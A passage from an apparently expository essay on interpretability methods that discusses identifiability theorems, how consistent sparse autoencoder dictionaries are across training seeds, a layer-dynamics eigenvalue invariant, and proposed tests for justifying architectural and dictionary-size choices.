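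To see why, suppose that size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ are independent and standard normal. Then $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ are too. A process that drew these two mixtures first and computed size and brightness from them would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so someone who sees only the pictures can't tell which pair was drawn first. If the factors have other distributions, one can reshape each into a normal distribution, mix them in the same way, and undo the reshaping.

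An assumption can pick out one basis among those that otherwise fit equally well. If the data are known to be a linear mixture of two uniformly distributed factors, the data points fill a parallelogram whose sides show the directions of the factors. An elementwise nonlinearity similarly singles out axes that a linear layer leaves undetermined.

The theorem is about factors that nobody observes, so it applies to a network's units only by analogy. Anyone with the weights can see the neurons without inferring them from samples. SAEs also assume sparsity. But someone who wants neurons or latents to match the true factors behind a text must assume something about how those factors produce text.

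### When an architecture suits its tasks

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, worked out one set of assumptions that is enough. They use hidden variables that are each 1 or −1. Any function of such variables is a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of variables in its largest product. For example, $z_1$ has degree 1 and $z_1z_2$ has degree 2. The theorem has three main conditions:

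- Every combination of the hidden variables can occur, and the data are an invertible function of them.
- The network solves many tasks exactly. Each task comes from picking a degree $k$ at random, with every degree possible, and then a random function of the hidden variables with degree at most $k$.
- Of all the possible solutions, the network learns the one with the lowest total degree, counting both its shared representation and the functions that solve the tasks from it.

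As the number of tasks grows without limit, the shared representation becomes a list of the hidden variables, with their order and signs left undetermined.

Which representation is simplest depends on the mix of tasks. With two hidden variables, for example, the task "output $z_2$" has degree 1 in the representation $(z_1, z_2)$ but degree 2 in $(w_1, w_2) = (z_1, z_1z_2)$, because $z_2 = w_1w_2$. For the task "output $z_1z_2$", the degrees are reversed. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all functions are equally likely to be tasks, every representation that keeps all the information has the same average complexity. The true variables have a lower average only because simple functions of them are more common as tasks.

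The architecture matters because it affects which functions a network can compute easily. Zhang and colleagues model this by changing the basis, which in their paper means a set of elementary functions instead of a set of directions in a layer. They call the new basis compatible if it leaves the degree of every product unchanged. With a compatible basis, the network still recovers the hidden variables, but with some incompatible ones it learns a scrambled version of them. In the example, an architecture that made $z_1z_2$ easy to compute and $z_2$ hard would favour $(w_1, w_2)$, because it could then easily compute $z_2$ as $w_1w_2$.

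This gives a designer a possible reason to choose one nonlinearity over another. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to fit polynomials. Ordinary ReLU networks failed outside the range of the training data, as they did in the earlier squaring example, but replacing half of the ReLUs with functions such as $x^2$ helped considerably. A similar change helped a transformer predict the motion of objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes, even though the original and modified transformers both had almost no training error.

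The theorem gives little guidance on building readable language models. It assumes that the network always finds the simplest solution, which real training may not do, and some of its tasks just require the network to output a hidden variable. A designer also rarely knows which functions are natural for predicting text, whereas Zhang and colleagues knew that they were fitting polynomials. They suggest giving a network several nonlinearities so that it can use those that suit the task, but their experiments are only a first test of that idea.

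### Getting the same dictionary twice

Similar mathematics might reduce the arbitrariness of SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely check whether repeated training runs produce the same features. They call two dictionaries strongly consistent if their directions match after reordering and rescaling. To measure this for dictionaries of $m$ latents with directions $a_i$ and $a'_i$, they find the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ and average the absolute cosine similarities:

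$$\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|\langle a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}.$$

They also adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which two dictionaries must be identical up to order and scale. Both must reconstruct the data exactly with at most $k$ active latents, and neither may produce the same vector from two different sets of activations that sparse. The data must also include a suitable collection of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, where $m$ is the number of latents. That is 940,800 examples for 16 latents with three active at once, and more than $10^{194}$ for 4,096 latents with 40 active. No dataset is that large, so the theorem can't guarantee that an SAE of that size is consistent, though it might still be.

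In an artificial test with 16 known directions, TopK SAEs recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty. The experimenters gave the TopK SAEs the correct dictionary size and the correct $k$, which an analyst of a real model doesn't know. On language model activations, TopK SAEs trained from different seeds had an average similarity of about 0.80.

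That result may be compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents, even though it sounds much better. If 60% of latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80. Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK SAEs were less stable than SAEs with an L1 penalty, so TopK's advantage in the artificial test may not carry over to real models.

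Two SAEs can even have the same dictionary and describe an input differently. Suppose a dictionary includes the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, ignoring their lengths, and two latents may be active at once. Then

$$(3,3) = 3(1,0) + 3(0,1) = (2,1) + (1,2).$$

Both descriptions are exact and equally sparse, but they share no latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a similar construction to prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough for identifiability. It defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and nearly the same activations on every input, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

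Nelson and colleagues prove that this holds if reconstruction error is low, the inputs activate varied combinations of latents, and the latents active on any two inputs have nearly perpendicular directions. The four directions above fail the last condition because they all lie in one plane. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof with a computer proof system, found that their original assumption about variety was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

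They then tried three changes to a TopK SAE: allowing negative activations (AbsTopK), adding a penalty that pushes directions that are active together closer to perpendicular, and using a more powerful encoder that computes the activations in five steps. The table shows how well runs with different seeds agreed for one layer of Pythia-160M. Overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

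| SAE version | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

Each SAE had 40 active latents per input, so an overlap of 0.631 means two runs shared about 31 of them, compared with 23 for TopK. On artificial data, the full set of changes raised the overlap to 0.997. On Pythia, the same changes gave the best reconstruction but the worst agreement by both measures in the table, although activation sizes agreed better than with TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Greater stability brought no clear gain in a test of how well latents pick out known concepts, where all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

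Better SAE design can therefore reduce the effect of the random seed. But every SAE in the table had 4,096 latents and the same $k$, so even perfect agreement between seeds wouldn't show that those were the right settings. Agreement between separately trained networks wouldn't show this either. Peng and colleagues' evidence that many directions recur at larger dictionary sizes is more relevant to the analyst's choice of settings.

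### An invariant that is hard to read

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for a property of the model that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. They treat a transformer's layers as steps in time. At each step, one token's residual stream goes from $x_\ell$ to $x_{\ell+1}$, and attention adds an input $u_\ell$ from other tokens. The analyst picks a list of functions of the residual stream, written $\Psi(x)$, and fits two matrices:

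$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(x_\ell) + B\,u_\ell.$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ describe how certain combinations of these functions grow, shrink or rotate from one layer to the next. Suppose a quantity $a$ doubles at each layer and $b$ halves. The eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5. If the analyst instead tracks $a+b$ and $a-b$, the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0.75\\ 0.75 & 1.25\end{pmatrix},$$

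but its eigenvalues are still 2 and 0.5. Dhor and Chen prove that the same is true of any invertible change of axes. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the estimated eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of samples. On the language model Qwen3-8B-Base, the worst error fell at almost exactly this rate. On GPT-2 small it fell more slowly.

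The analyst still has to choose the functions. In the example, adding $a^2$ to the list adds an eigenvalue of 4, because $a^2$ quadruples when $a$ doubles. The eigenvalues therefore depend on both the model and the chosen functions. The proof also requires that, apart from the contribution of attention, each function's value after a layer be a combination of the listed functions' values before it. The lists that Dhor and Chen used meet this condition only approximately. Using a different convention for attention also shifted the eigenvalues by five to nine times as much as they typically differed between two halves of the data.

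The lack of this closure condition is probably not the main reason that SAE latents vary between runs. Dhor and Chen argue that SAEs are unstable because their training ignores the condition, but they prove only that their own guarantee doesn't cover SAEs. Nelson and colleagues' theorem gives conditions for stable SAEs, and closure isn't one of them. When Dhor and Chen added a penalty that pushed SAEs towards closure, the eigenvalues became 41% more reproducible, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds fell from 0.526 to 0.428.

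Their comparison of SAEs with other lists of functions also depended on which latents they chose, since they could use only a few dozen of each SAE's many thousands. The SAEs were about twice as far from closure as the researchers' own list when the most frequently active latents were used, but closer than that list when the latents with the most variable activations were used.

The eigenvalues also don't explain much about what a model does. In one test, GPT-2 had to name the recipient in a sentence about two people. Removing the eight most relevant directions found by the new method reduced the model's preference for the right name by 25%, while removing eight principal components reduced it by 60%. The 16 most relevant directions also changed a lot between samples of data. Dhor and Chen report these failures and conclude that being able to identify a direction is different from being able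 to interpret it.

### Letting the task decide

Leask and colleagues advise analysts to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. They cite an earlier finding that a large SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked, so an analyst studying how a model distinguishes sodium from potassium has a reason to use the larger one. They also describe a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded characters. Someone who only wants to detect base64 would find the single latent more convenient.

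Choosing by task is a good answer as long as the analyst can state the goal without mentioning the units. "Find the dictionary that gives the most convincing story" isn't an independent goal. The analyst should also choose the dictionary size on one set of examples and check it on another, since trying many sizes makes it likely that one will do well by luck. Even if a size works well for detecting base64, that gives no particular reason to think the dictionary lists everything the model represents.

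Sometimes the task doesn't determine the choice. Arora and colleagues compared several SAE widths on Gemma 2 and found that width made little difference to circuit size, so an analyst who cares only about circuit size could pick any of them.

### Four tests for a choice

If no method can avoid choosing, it's more useful to ask what would justify a choice. The four tests below are a proposal based on the arguments so far, not an established standard.

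1. Does the choice change what the model does? The counterfactual argument for an architectural basis relies on this. SAE settings fail, as does a rotation that the surrounding weights can undo.
2. Do the units survive when someone varies the choice? Because units also differ between random seeds, the experimenter has to compare the effect of the setting with the effect of the seed. Dhor and Chen learned this when their test for telling models apart also separated every pair of Pythia runs that differed only in seed.
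3. Does an independent goal fix the choice? The goal could be accurate prediction, a small circuit or success at a particular task.
4. Do researchers report the choice so that others can vary it? This requires the exact setting and enough detail to train another version.

A design choice can change what the model does and still be arbitrary. A random seed changes which neurons a network learns, and a width of one neuron would ruin its predictions, but neither fact is a reason to pick that seed or that width.

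The table applies the tests to the main settings. "Not tested" means none of the studies discussed so far ran the experiment, though others may have.

| Setting | Changes the model? | Do the units survive? | Does a goal fix it? | Can others vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Yes | Not tested in readable networks | Partly: predictions and circuits both improve with width | Yes: *Sparse Transformer* has public models at seven widths |
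| Nonlinearity | Its shape usually does; its axes often don't | Not tested neuron by neuron | Partly: some functions suit some tasks better | Yes, by retraining |
| Weight sparsity | Yes | Not tested | No: small circuits and on-off units favour different levels | Yes: Drori trained smaller versions |
| Activation sparsity | Yes | Not tested | Partly: Gao and colleagues found that a moderate amount works best | Yes: *Sparse Transformer* has public models at five levels |
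| Dictionary size | No | Partly: many directions recur in larger SAEs, but some latents split or combine | Sometimes, if the task needs finer or coarser latents | Yes, by training another SAE |
| Sparsity penalty | No | Not tested systematically; Peng and colleagues give one example | Partly: it should suit the data, whose sparsity is unknown | Yes, by training another SAE |

The architectural route does better on whether a choice changes the model, but SAEs have more evidence on whether units survive, partly because they are quicker to train. Nelson and colleagues needed about four hours to train a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, so an analyst can try many settings on one model. A designer has to train a new network for each setting, and weight-sparse networks need a lot of compute for their ability. The analyst's choices may therefore be easier to defend in practice, even though they have no effect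 on the model.

Weight sparsity is the hardest of the designer's settings to justify. It changes the model, but the best level depends on the goal, and none of these studies checked whether the same units appear at different levels. This missing check matters more for attention and residual channels than for neurons, because the nonlinearity already singles out the neurons' axes.
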